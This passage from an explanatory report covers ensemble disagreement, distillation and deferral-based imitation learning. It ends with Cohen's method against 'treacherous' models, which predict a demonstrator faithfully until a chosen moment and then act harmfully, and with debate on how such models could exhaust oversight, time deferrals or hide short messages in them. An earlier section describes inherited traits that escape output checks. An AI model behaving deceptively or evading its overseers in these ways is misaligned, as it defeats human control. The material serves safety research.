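Later experiments found that how strongly traits transfer from teacher to student varies greatly with the training method. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small add-on to a model's weights instead of all the weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that traits transferred best with add-ons of intermediate size and not at all when every weight was trained. Feng and colleagues partly corrected this result by choosing a suitable learning rate for each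 size, and traits then transferred most strongly with the smallest add-ons. A student trained on about 26,000 number lists from a cat-loving teacher named the cat 87% of the time with the smallest add-on, but only 3% when every weight was trained. Training on more distinct examples also strengthened the effect.

The starting model matters too. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small language models on number lists from teachers that preferred a certain animal, and trained control students on lists from models without the preference. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did, and the typical gain among those students.

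| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The first four rows are for one model family, Pythia, and the percentages cover many training settings, some of which suited the effect better than others. The trait was much weaker, but still present, in students that did not share the teacher's model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests this is because part of the signal in a teacher's outputs is specific to that teacher's model.

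An ensemble of students with different starting models would therefore share less of a teacher's trait if they learnt from the teacher's text. Learning from its probabilities could remove that advantage. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's full probabilities, a preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs with different starting models. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student picked up more of the preference from that teacher than from one built on the student's own starting model.

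Two students of the same teacher may still give different answers if the trait doesn't show in every answer. Suppose two students each name the cat 87% of the time, independently of each other. They disagree at least 23% of the time, and the system defers those inputs to the teacher. If the teacher always names the cat, the system's final answer is the cat more than 98% of the time, so deferring makes the unwanted trait more common than it was in either student.

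Students trained on the same set of outputs may also show the trait to a similar degree. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed for generating the teacher's data mattered much more than the seed for training the student. Giving each student its own teacher outputs might therefore make the students differ more, but the fallback would still have the trait.

A student can keep an inherited trait that its outputs don't show. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls through ten generations by training each student on number lists from the previous one. The first students mentioned owls in 55.6% of their answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The tenth generation stopped mentioning owls when the researchers removed the model's standard opening instructions, but a measurement of its internal values still detected the trait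 on every prompt. In that setting, comparing the students' outputs with each other or with the teacher's would not reveal the trait.

### Distilling an ensemble into one student

A developer may also want to distil an ensemble, because running one student takes much less computation than running all the members. The student usually learns the average of the members' probabilities, which hides their disagreement. It learns to output 0.5 whether two members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 or both assign 0.5.

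In *Efficient Evaluation-Time Uncertainty Estimation by Improved Distillation*, Englesson and Azizpour (2019) found that a student trained on the ensemble's average gave probabilities about as good as the ensemble's on ordinary test photographs, but was more overconfident than the ensemble on unfamiliar pictures of house numbers. The student became less overconfident when the ensemble labelled each cropped or mirrored copy of a training image separately, instead of reusing its label for the original.

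Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, instead train the student to predict the whole spread of the members' answers. The student outputs a positive number $\alpha_c$ for each label $c$. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of probabilities. The student's average prediction for label $c$ is

$$\bar p_c=\frac{\alpha_c}{\sum_j\alpha_j}.$$

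For a fixed average, a larger sum means that the members' predictions are closer together. With two labels, the values 50 and 50 describe members that all give each label a probability of roughly 50%, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 describe members that mostly give one label or the other a probability near 1. Both pairs have the same average, but the mutual information, the measure of disagreement used for deep ensembles, is 0.01 bits for the first and 0.44 bits for the second. Training adjusts the values to make the members' actual predictions as likely as possible under the distribution.

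Malinin and colleagues distilled ensembles of 100 networks into individual student networks. On CIFAR-100, a single network trained normally misclassified 30.4% of test images and the ensemble 26.3%. A student trained to match the ensemble's average prediction misclassified 28.0%, and one trained to match the distribution of its members' predictions misclassified 27.9%, so both kept more than half of the ensemble's gain in accuracy.

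The difference was larger for detecting unfamiliar images. The table gives the AUROC for two unfamiliar sets, scenes from LSUN and objects from TinyImageNet. The ensemble and the students of the distribution use mutual information. The other models cannot provide it, so they use the entropy of their predictions.

| Model | LSUN | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.756 | 0.705 |
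| Ensemble of 100 | 0.884 | 0.817 |
| Student of the average | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Student of the average, with extra images | 0.806 | 0.742 |
| Student of the distribution | 0.838 | 0.772 |
| Student of the distribution, with extra images | 0.865 | 0.805 |

The student trained on the ensemble's average prediction did slightly worse than an ordinary network, while the student trained on the distribution of the members' predictions recovered more than half of the ensemble's advantage. Adding images from another collection, CIFAR-10, with labels provided by the ensemble, helped both kinds of student. The differences between the models were much smaller when CIFAR-10 was the familiar set.

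Training the student on extra inputs helps because the ensemble's members hardly disagree on the images they were trained on. On an artificial three-spiral dataset, a student trained only on inputs from the training region predicted low disagreement in some areas far from it. A Dirichlet distribution is also too simple to represent some patterns of disagreement, such as members splitting into two groups. On unfamiliar images, the student overestimated the ensemble's uncertainty.

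In *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021), Nam, Yoon and colleagues addressed the lack of disagreement on training images in another way. Their student contains several subnetworks that share most of their weights, and each learns from a different ensemble member. With ordinary distillation, the subnetworks disagreed very little on test images. The researchers then changed each training image slightly, in a direction that strongly shifts one member's outputs. This makes the members disagree about the image, and the subnetworks can learn that disagreement.

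On CIFAR-100, Nam and colleagues calculated how many ordinary networks an ensemble would need to match the quality of the student's probabilities. For a student of a four-member ensemble, the number was 1.6 with ordinary distillation and 3.3 with the altered images. The usual random noise did not help. The student had a quarter of the ensemble's parameters, and its accuracy rose from 80.5% to 81.9%, compared with 82.5% for the ensemble.

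These methods make an existing disagreement signal cheaper to compute. They can't add disagreement that the original ensemble lacked.

### Checking a sample of the kept inputs

To find a dropped exception, an operator has to check inputs on which the students agree. The teacher can do this for a random sample of them. Suppose the rule about the enzyme deficiency matters for 0.2% of kept prescriptions, and every student gets these wrong. If a share $p$ of kept inputs has the fault, a random sample of $n$ contains none of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this probability can be at most 0.05, so

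$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

The approximation, known as the rule of three, holds because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. At 0.2%, the exact answer is 1,497 prescriptions and the approximation gives 1,500. Conversely, if $n$ random checks find no fault, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below $3/n$.

The check adds relatively little work in a large system. If the students handle 125,000 prescriptions and defer 20% of them, the teacher already answers 25,000, and checking another 1,500 adds 6% to its work. But finding an exception that affects only one kept input in 10,000 would require about 30,000 checks, more than the teacher's original workload of 25,000.

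One example may not be enough to recognise the pattern. A sample of 1,500 contains three of the affected prescriptions on average. If, for unrelated reasons, the students also agree with each other but not with the teacher on 1% of kept inputs, the sample contains about 15 of those as well. A person has to notice that a few of these roughly 18 differences have the same cause. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least three affected prescriptions, they would need to make about 3,150 checks.

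Far fewer checks are needed if reviewers know which group of prescriptions to check. If all the affected prescriptions are for one drug that makes up 2% of kept inputs, the fault affects 10% of the kept prescriptions for that drug, and 29 random checks within that group give a 95% chance of finding a case. Like stress tests that break results down by group, this works only if someone thinks of the right group. Random checks of everyday prescriptions would also be unlikely to find a fault that appears only on deliberately chosen inputs.

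Comparing the students' shared answers with the teacher's can reveal an exception that only the students have lost, but not an error they inherited from the teacher. After 1,500 checks without a difference, the operator knows that the students rarely agree on an answer that differs from the teacher's. The students and the teacher could still be wrong about the dose limit in every one of those prescriptions. Finding that error requires a different source of answers, such as a pharmacist or a published dosing table.

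The check must also use the same instructions as the deployed system. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a student that had inherited a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when given the opening instructions from its training, but in only 12.9% without them. An operator who left those instructions out of the check could easily miss the preference.

### Making the students less alike

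Training each student on different distillation data helps most with coverage gaps. Suppose prescriptions for children make up one in 10,000 of the available inputs, each student learns from 10,000 random inputs, and one example is enough to learn the case. A sample contains no such prescription 37% of the time, so three students trained on the same sample all miss the case 37% of the time. If each has its own sample, all three miss it only 5% of the time. In 70% of ensembles, some but not all of the students learn the case, so disagreement can reveal it. Because the teacher can label any input, an operator could also add rare types of prescription to the training data. Training students to disagree on unlabelled inputs could expose a shortcut they would otherwise share.

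A different architecture may change which features a student learns and which exceptions it loses, but this is not guaranteed. Stanton and colleagues found similarly imperfect copies with two quite different designs of image network. If a small student cannot represent an exception that a larger one can, adding one larger student would turn the shared error into a disagreement, but the ensemble would have to run the larger model on every input.

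Only a different teacher can provide new evidence about an inherited error. If three students learn a wrong dose limit from one teacher and a fourth learns the correct limit from another, the fourth will disagree and the ensemble will defer, which helps only if the fallback is someone or something other than the first teacher. Retraining the same teacher from a new random start would probably add little, because students of independent teachers agreed closely in the tests by Stanton and colleagues. Even teachers from separate companies may share the error.

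## Imitating policies that hand control back to the demonstrator

When a model controls a car or a robot, a wrong action changes the next input, unlike a wrong answer in most of the earlier cases. A policy is a rule that chooses an action from what has happened so far, and imitation learning trains a policy to copy a demonstrator, such as a human driver. If all the members of an ensemble agree on steering slightly too far to the right, the system keeps that action because they agree. The car then moves towards the kerb, and the next camera image is one that the demonstrator's driving rarely produced. The members were trained on few such images, so their next error may be larger.

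Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, cite an older bound on how an imitator's errors compound. If an imitator errs on a share $\varepsilon$ of the situations that the demonstrator meets, the bound on its errors over $T$ steps is $T^2\varepsilon$, rather than the $T\varepsilon$ expected if errors didn't affect later situations. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that is 10 errors instead of 0.1. Disagreement can limit the damage if it rises in the unfamiliar situations that follow a first error, because the ensemble can then defer before a disaster, but it doesn't help if the first error is itself disastrous.

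### Two tests before the imitator acts

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, trains an imitator in rounds. In each round, the imitator and the demonstrator share control, and the demonstrator labels each situation they reach with the right action. The imitator then trains on all the labels collected so far, which include ways to recover from its mistakes. However, letting a poor imitator act can be dangerous.

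Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, therefore let the imitator act only if it passes two tests. If the members' actions have mean $\bar a$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the demonstrator would choose $a^*$, the tests are

$$\lVert\bar a-a^*\rVert^2\le\tau\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sigma^2\le\chi.$$

The imitator acts only if its action is close enough to the demonstrator's and the ensemble's members disagree little enough. Otherwise, the demonstrator acts. The limit on disagreement assumes that demonstrators usually avoid danger, so unfamiliar situations are more likely to be dangerous.

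The table shows three cases in which each of five ensemble members chooses a motor's torque between −1 and 1. The thresholds are 0.1 for discrepancy and 0.001 for doubt.

| Members' torques | Variance | Demonstrator's torque | Squared difference from mean | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | 0.0002 | 0.55 | 0.0025 | Imitator |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.50, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.0025 | Demonstrator |
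| 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | 0.0002 | −0.50 | 1.00 | Demonstrator |

In the second row, the ensemble's mean action is nearly right by chance, and only the doubt test stops the imitator from acting. In the third, the members share an error, and only the discrepancy test catches it. But the discrepancy test needs the demonstrator's action whenever the ensemble agrees, and the demonstrator acts at all the other steps. The combined rule therefore makes training safer but still requires an action from the demonstrator at every step. Once the demonstrator leaves, only the doubt test can be used, and it misses the shared error in the third row.

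Menda and colleagues first compared the tests on a simulated pendulum that a motor has to hold in position, with a fixed control law as the demonstrator and an ensemble of ten networks. They set the thresholds so that each test let the imitator act in the same share of possible states. The doubt test let it act near labeled states, while the discrepancy test let it act in scattered states where its action happened to match the demonstrator's, and these were often dangerous.

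They then fixed the thresholds in advance and repeated six rounds of training 30 times. With the doubt test at 0.001, the pendulum never left the region from which the demonstrator could recover. With the discrepancy test, it sometimes did at thresholds of both 0.1 and 0.05. The stricter threshold reduced these failures but made the imitator learn less well.

The second task was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot controlled by six numbers. Menda and colleagues used five networks and seven rounds of training, and repeated each setting 100 times. For the same loss of performance during shared control, the doubt test produced a better imitator than the discrepancy test. Using both tests always improved performance during shared control, and at one setting it also produced a slightly better imitator than doubt alone. The task had no direct measure of safety, so the researchers used the robot's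 score instead. They point out that some tasks force the demonstrator close to danger, so a familiar state may not be safe.

### Sharing control, or working without a demonstrator

Switching control between the imitator and the demonstrator can change the command abruptly. If the imitator's command is 0.2 and the demonstrator's is 0.8, the command jumps by 0.6 in a single step, which could make a walking robot fall. *CubeDAgger* (Kobayashi, 2026) replaces the switch with a weighted compromise between the demonstrator's action and the ensemble members' actions. With half the weight on the demonstrator, the command in this example could be 0.5. The demonstrator's weight rises when the members' actions are far from the demonstrator's. Training also keeps the members' deviations from the demonstrator within a chosen limit, because otherwise it is hard to predict what effect a given threshold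 will have.

Kobayashi tested EnsembleDAgger and CubeDAgger on a four-legged robot that scoops up three balls with a net, with 30 minutes of human guidance. With EnsembleDAgger, the demonstrator had to give exaggerated commands to regain control, and the sudden switches caused collisions with walls. The resulting imitator never scooped up all three balls. With CubeDAgger, the robot scooped up all three by the end of each of three training runs, and the final imitators succeeded in 8 of 15 tests. The comparison is limited because EnsembleDAgger was so hard on the demonstrator that Kobayashi ran it only once. CubeDAgger makes shared control smoother but doesn't save the demonstrator's time, because it needs the demonstrator at every step of training.

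Recent failure detectors need no demonstrator while the robot works. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) train a score on successful demonstrations, so that unusual situations score high. They then use further successful runs to set a threshold that changes during the task. The method guarantees a chosen probability, such as 95%, that a new successful run stays below the threshold throughout. This limits false alarms but not missed failures. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) computes a score from the latest observations and actions, and also sets its threshold from successful runs.

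Xu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy across failed and successful runs, and the best scores averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. They left out ensembles because of the computation required and because one of the methods they tested had beaten ensembles in earlier work. When the real robots started from unfamiliar conditions, thresholds set using ordinary runs sometimes flagged almost every run, including successful ones.

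*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) describes a robot that asks for help when its estimated range of possible errors is wide. When the range is narrow, the robot acts, but the demonstrator still steps in with a low probability. Like random checks of inputs that were not deferred, these interventions can reveal errors that the robot's uncertainty estimate does not.

### Several good ways to act

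When the outputs are actions, members can differ without any of them being wrong. In *Diff-DAgger*, Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024) describe a robot that can reach its goal by passing a circle clockwise or anticlockwise, and the demonstrations include both routes. Where the routes divide, one member may choose one route and another member the other. The variance is high, so the system defers, although either route would work and the situation is familiar. Raising the threshold would avoid this deferral but would also let the imitator act in more situations that are unfamiliar. Menda and colleagues had assumed that the demonstrator has mainly one way to act.

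Many robot policies plan a sequence of actions at once, which also makes disagreement harder to score. Two plans whose headings differ by one degree are 1.7 cm apart after one metre and 17 cm apart after ten. A disagreement score for the whole sequence can therefore be high even if the first few actions are almost the same, while a score for only those actions can miss a real difference later.

One alternative is to compare a policy with itself over time, since a robot that plans ahead keeps making new plans that overlap with earlier ones. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks the consistency of a policy's action distributions and its progress on the task. Xu and colleagues tested a consistency detector that samples 256 plans at each step. Because it compares whole distributions of plans, a policy that keeps giving both routes the same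 probability should not trigger an alarm. But the detector needed 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 seconds for their best score, and it usually detected failures only after a successful run would have ended.

Lee and colleagues use the training loss of a single diffusion policy, which turns random noise into a sequence of actions by removing the noise in stages. Their method adds noise to the planned actions and measures the policy's error in identifying that noise. The error should be low for any familiar route and high in an unfamiliar situation. The robot asks for help when the error stays above a high percentile of its training-data values for several steps in a row. They tested the method on three simulated tasks, including one where two demonstrators took turns, one preferring to rotate an object clockwise and the other anticlockwise. It predicted failures better than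 the action variance of five policies did, with an F1 score 42.7% higher on average. F1 combines the share of alarms that were justified with the share of failures detected.

Disagreement can also work as a signal if the method compares everything the policies have learnt instead of single actions. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method for policies that turn noise into actions by following a learnt velocity field. The method compares two policies' fields. If both policies have learnt both routes, their fields should be similar, even if one sampled action goes left and the other right.

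Keller and colleagues avoid the second policy by measuring how far a situation is from the training demonstrations in the first policy's internal values. With one training example at distance $r$, their score is

$$1-\frac{e^{-r^2/\ell^2}}{1+\lambda},$$

where $\ell$ sets the scale and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The score is close to 0 at the example, about 0.63 at distance $\ell$ and 0.98 at twice that distance. It doesn't depend on which action the demonstrator took, so a familiar fork in the route gets a low score.

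In simulated household tasks, this score was about as good as two-policy disagreement at ranking tasks by failure rate and at choosing what to pass to a stronger policy, and it was up to about 50 times faster. But Keller and colleagues found that these tests mainly measure how well a score identifies tasks with few demonstrations. They then changed the robot's inputs, for example by moving a camera. When the stronger policy had been trained on such changes, one version of the score was better than disagreement at choosing what to pass to it within a task. But a score that measures unfamiliarity can't detect errors in familiar situations, such as those that occur when the policy hasn't learnt an exception in the demonstrations.

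### The lowest probability among the leading models

Cohen and colleagues use models that give each action a probability, so the method can handle situations with several good ways to act. If two models both give each of two routes a probability of 50%, they agree, and the system has no reason to defer. The method also extends the unanimity guarantee for fixed rules to demonstrators whose choices are partly random.

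The imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator, which may be infinite, and gives each model $\pi$ a prior weight $w(\pi)$. After the history $h$, the weight becomes

$$w(\pi\mid h)\propto w(\pi)\prod_{k}\pi(a_k\mid h_k),$$

where $k$ runs over the steps at which the demonstrator acted, $a_k$ is the action chosen and $h_k$ is the history before it. Models that gave those actions a high probability gain weight. The imitator's own actions don't count as evidence.

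The imitator then ranks the models by weight and selects the leading ones. The model in place $n$ qualifies if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the total weight of the first $n$ models, so a smaller $\alpha$ admits more of them. For each action $a$, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any leading model gives it:

$$p(a)=\min_{\pi\ \text{leading}}\pi(a\mid h).$$

If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. The imitator defers with the leftover probability, $q=1-\sum_a p(a)$, and the demonstrator then chooses the action.

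For example, suppose a driving system has two models and two possible actions, and $\alpha$ is 0.05.

| | Weight | Brake | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Lowest probability | | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Both models qualify because B's weight of 0.20 is more than 0.05 times the total weight of 1. The imitator brakes with probability 0.60, continues with probability 0.10 and defers with probability 0.30. If it defers and the demonstrator brakes, A's weight rises to $0.72/0.84$, or about 0.86. If the demonstrator continues, both weights become 0.50. If B's weight falls below 0.05, B no longer qualifies and the imitator copies A without deferring.

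If A describes the demonstrator correctly, the car continues with a total probability of $0.10+0.30\times0.10$, or 0.13, instead of 0.10. In general, as long as the true model is among the leading ones, no action is more than $1+q$ times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in control, so an action the demonstrator would never take has probability zero.

### What the theorems guarantee

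The theorems assume realizability. Let $w_d$ be the prior weight of the true model of the demonstrator. This model stays among the leading ones forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w_d$, so $\alpha$ has to be much smaller than $w_d$.

The probability of deferring tends to zero. More precisely, if $q_t$ is this probability at step $t$ and $|A|$ is the number of possible actions, then

$$E\Bigl[\sum_t q_t^3\Bigr]\le\frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w_d}+12\right).$$

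The imitator may keep deferring forever, but less and less often. For example, a deferral probability of $1/\sqrt t$ at step $t$ would fit a bound of this kind and would cause about 2,000 deferrals in the first million steps.

As long as the true model stays among the leading ones, the imitator's action probabilities also converge to the demonstrator's. If the world responds only to the actions, and not to who chose them, events unfold similarly. Events that are very unlikely with the demonstrator in control therefore stay unlikely with the imitator in control. This last bound is weak, because once the demonstrator's probability of such an event is extremely small, squaring that probability lowers the imitator's bound only by a factor of about eight.

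Earlier theory covered only tasks that restart, such as driving in a simulator that provides a new car after each crash. Cohen and colleagues' results don't require restarts, so they could also apply to a sales representative, who can't restart a relationship with a client.

In a simulation that illustrates the method, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the agent says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are $3^{12}$, or 531,441, possible models. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly don't match the right probabilities. For example, a client who always wants a Michelin star leaves if the agent ever recommends a restaurant without one.

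With $\alpha$ at $10^{-14}$, the imitator deferred an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps (1.5%) over 20 runs, and no client ever left. A client asked for a recommendation at only three eighths of the steps, and all the models agree at the others, so the imitator deferred on about 4% of the requests. If the models have equal prior weights, the theorem's bound for this example is about $2\times10^{50}$, which is too large to help predict how often the imitator will defer in practice.

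After 1,000 steps, the best-supported model gave one combination of features a probability of 2/9, while another leading model gave it 1/9. The imitator therefore chose that combination itself with probability 1/9 and left the remaining 1/9 to the agent.

### Models that behave well until a chosen moment

In a 2021 post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen presented the method as a defence against what AI safety researchers call a treacherous turn. A search through many models might find one that pursues its own goal. That model could predict the demonstrator perfectly to keep its weight, then predict a harmful action when the system would carry it out. Tests on past data can't reveal this, because the model has made no errors yet.

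With Cohen's method, the imitator won't take a harmful action even if thousands of treacherous models agree on it, provided the true model is among the leading ones and gives that action zero probability. Instead, the imitator defers to the demonstrator, whose choice then counts against the treacherous models. Commenters on the post mostly discussed how many deferrals this protection would need and whether its assumptions could hold.

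Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a case in which $N$ models have equal weight, one of them is true, and the system faces $N$ decisions. On one decision, all the bad models predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, all the models but one predict the right action, and the exception is a different bad model each time. Every decision therefore splits the models $N-1$ to one, and the system has no way to identify the decision on which the single dissenter is right, so it has to defer every time.

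With 1,000 models, that means 1,000 deferrals, whereas ten would be enough if each deferral removed half the models. The number of deferrals grows in proportion to $1/w_d$, and $w_d$ would be extremely small for a detailed model of a person. Cohen agreed that the method can do no better than this in the worst case, and that the proven bound is worse.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a rule that needs fewer deferrals if we know a lower bound $\delta$ on the true model's prior weight and an upper bound $\varepsilon$ on the total prior weight of all the bad models. The sketch covers two actions, 0 and 1, and models that each predict one action with certainty. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the total prior weights of the models that have made no errors and now predict 0 and 1, respectively. The system outputs 0 if $p_0>p_1+\varepsilon$ or if none of these models predicts 1. It outputs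 1 if $p_1>p_0+\varepsilon$ or if none of them predicts 0. Otherwise, it defers.

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.10, the system acts when the two sides have weights of 0.60 and 0.35. Even if all the bad models were on the heavier side, removing them would leave 0.50 against 0.35. Weights of 0.50 and 0.45 are too close, so the system defers.

At first, each deferral removes nearly half of the remaining weight, because the two sides are almost equal. Once the total has fallen to about $\varepsilon$, each deferral still removes at least one model of weight $\delta$ or more. The number of deferrals is therefore roughly

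$$\log_2\frac1\varepsilon+\frac\varepsilon\delta.$$

If $\delta$ is one in a million and $\varepsilon$ is one in 100,000, this is about 27, compared with up to a million in Christiano's case. Kosoy also assumed that predictions are safe if they come only from models that aren't bad, and that deferring never makes safe behaviour unsafe.

Christiano accepted that this settles the question for demonstrators who don't act randomly, and expected a bound of about $\varepsilon^2/\delta^2$ for those who do. But he thought the ratio $\varepsilon/\delta$ might well be $2^{100}$ or more. In a simple prior, each extra bit in a model's description halves the model's weight. A ratio of $2^{100}$ would arise if the true model needed 100 more bits than an effective treacherous one, a very small difference if the models are a trillion bits long.

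Cohen gave several reasons for optimism. Most wrong models would fail on ordinary observations, so the first deferrals would remove many at a time. Cohen also expected treacherous models to tend to act at the same important moments, so that one deferral would expose many of them. Christiano objected that a treacherous model gains nothing by acting when the system is sure to defer, so capable ones would act at different moments. Cohen replied that this would help the group by using up the demonstrator's time, but not the models that act first and lose their weight.

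They also disagreed about the ratio. Cohen's best guess was that the true model is simpler, because a treacherous one must predict the demonstrator and also decide when to stop doing so. Christiano answered that a short program can generate a longer one and run it, so part of a program can be longer than the whole. A treacherous model might therefore be a short program that works out how the demonstrator behaves. Neither proved their view, and the number of deferrals depends heavily on who is right.

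### Other objections

A computer model is unlikely to match a human demonstrator exactly, so realizability will usually fail. Cohen and colleagues think the best available approximation might be good enough if it gives disasters a low probability, but they haven't proved this. If several harmless models each capture different habits of the demonstrator, a run of unusual events could push all of them out of the leading set and leave only treacherous models in it.

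Setting $\alpha$ too high can have the same effect even if the true model is available. One commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* imagined $10^{10}$ models that have all predicted equally well so far. With $\alpha$ at $10^{-4}$, only 10,000 of them are included. If the system breaks ties at random, the true model has a one in a million chance of being among them. If all the others turn harmful at the same moment, the imitator will almost certainly follow them. The true model is certain to be included only if $\alpha$ is at most $10^{-10}$.

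Running many models also takes a lot of computation. Christiano expected efficient learning methods to run a single model most of the time, as a trained neural network does, so the imitation method could need about $\varepsilon/\delta$ times as much computation. Kosoy suggested approximating the leading models with networks trained from different random starts. Evan Hubinger replied that models from the same training process are likely to behave very similarly. Another commenter worried that all the leading models might share an error. Cohen agreed that this could happen with neural networks and said the solution applies only to idealised Bayesian reasoning.

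A bad model can also influence when the system defers, because one dissenting model is enough to cause a deferral. It could force one just after a driver has looked away from the road. An early warning would give the driver time to prepare but would cause some false alarms. The timing could also convey a short message, since choosing one moment out of a million conveys about 20 bits. The demonstrator's action after each deferral counts against the model, so it can't force deferrals indefinitely.

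Christiano's last concern was that all the systems that defer might stop at once. If a million systems each defer 0.1% of the time, independently, about 1,000 need a person at any moment. But if they use similar models and meet the same unfamiliar event, all million may need a person at the same time, while less careful systems keep acting. In response, Kosoy proposed starting with a single AI project that works out how to organise a world with so many AI systems, instead of relying on people to supervise them all. This avoids the overload at first, but someone would still have to respond whenever the project deferred.
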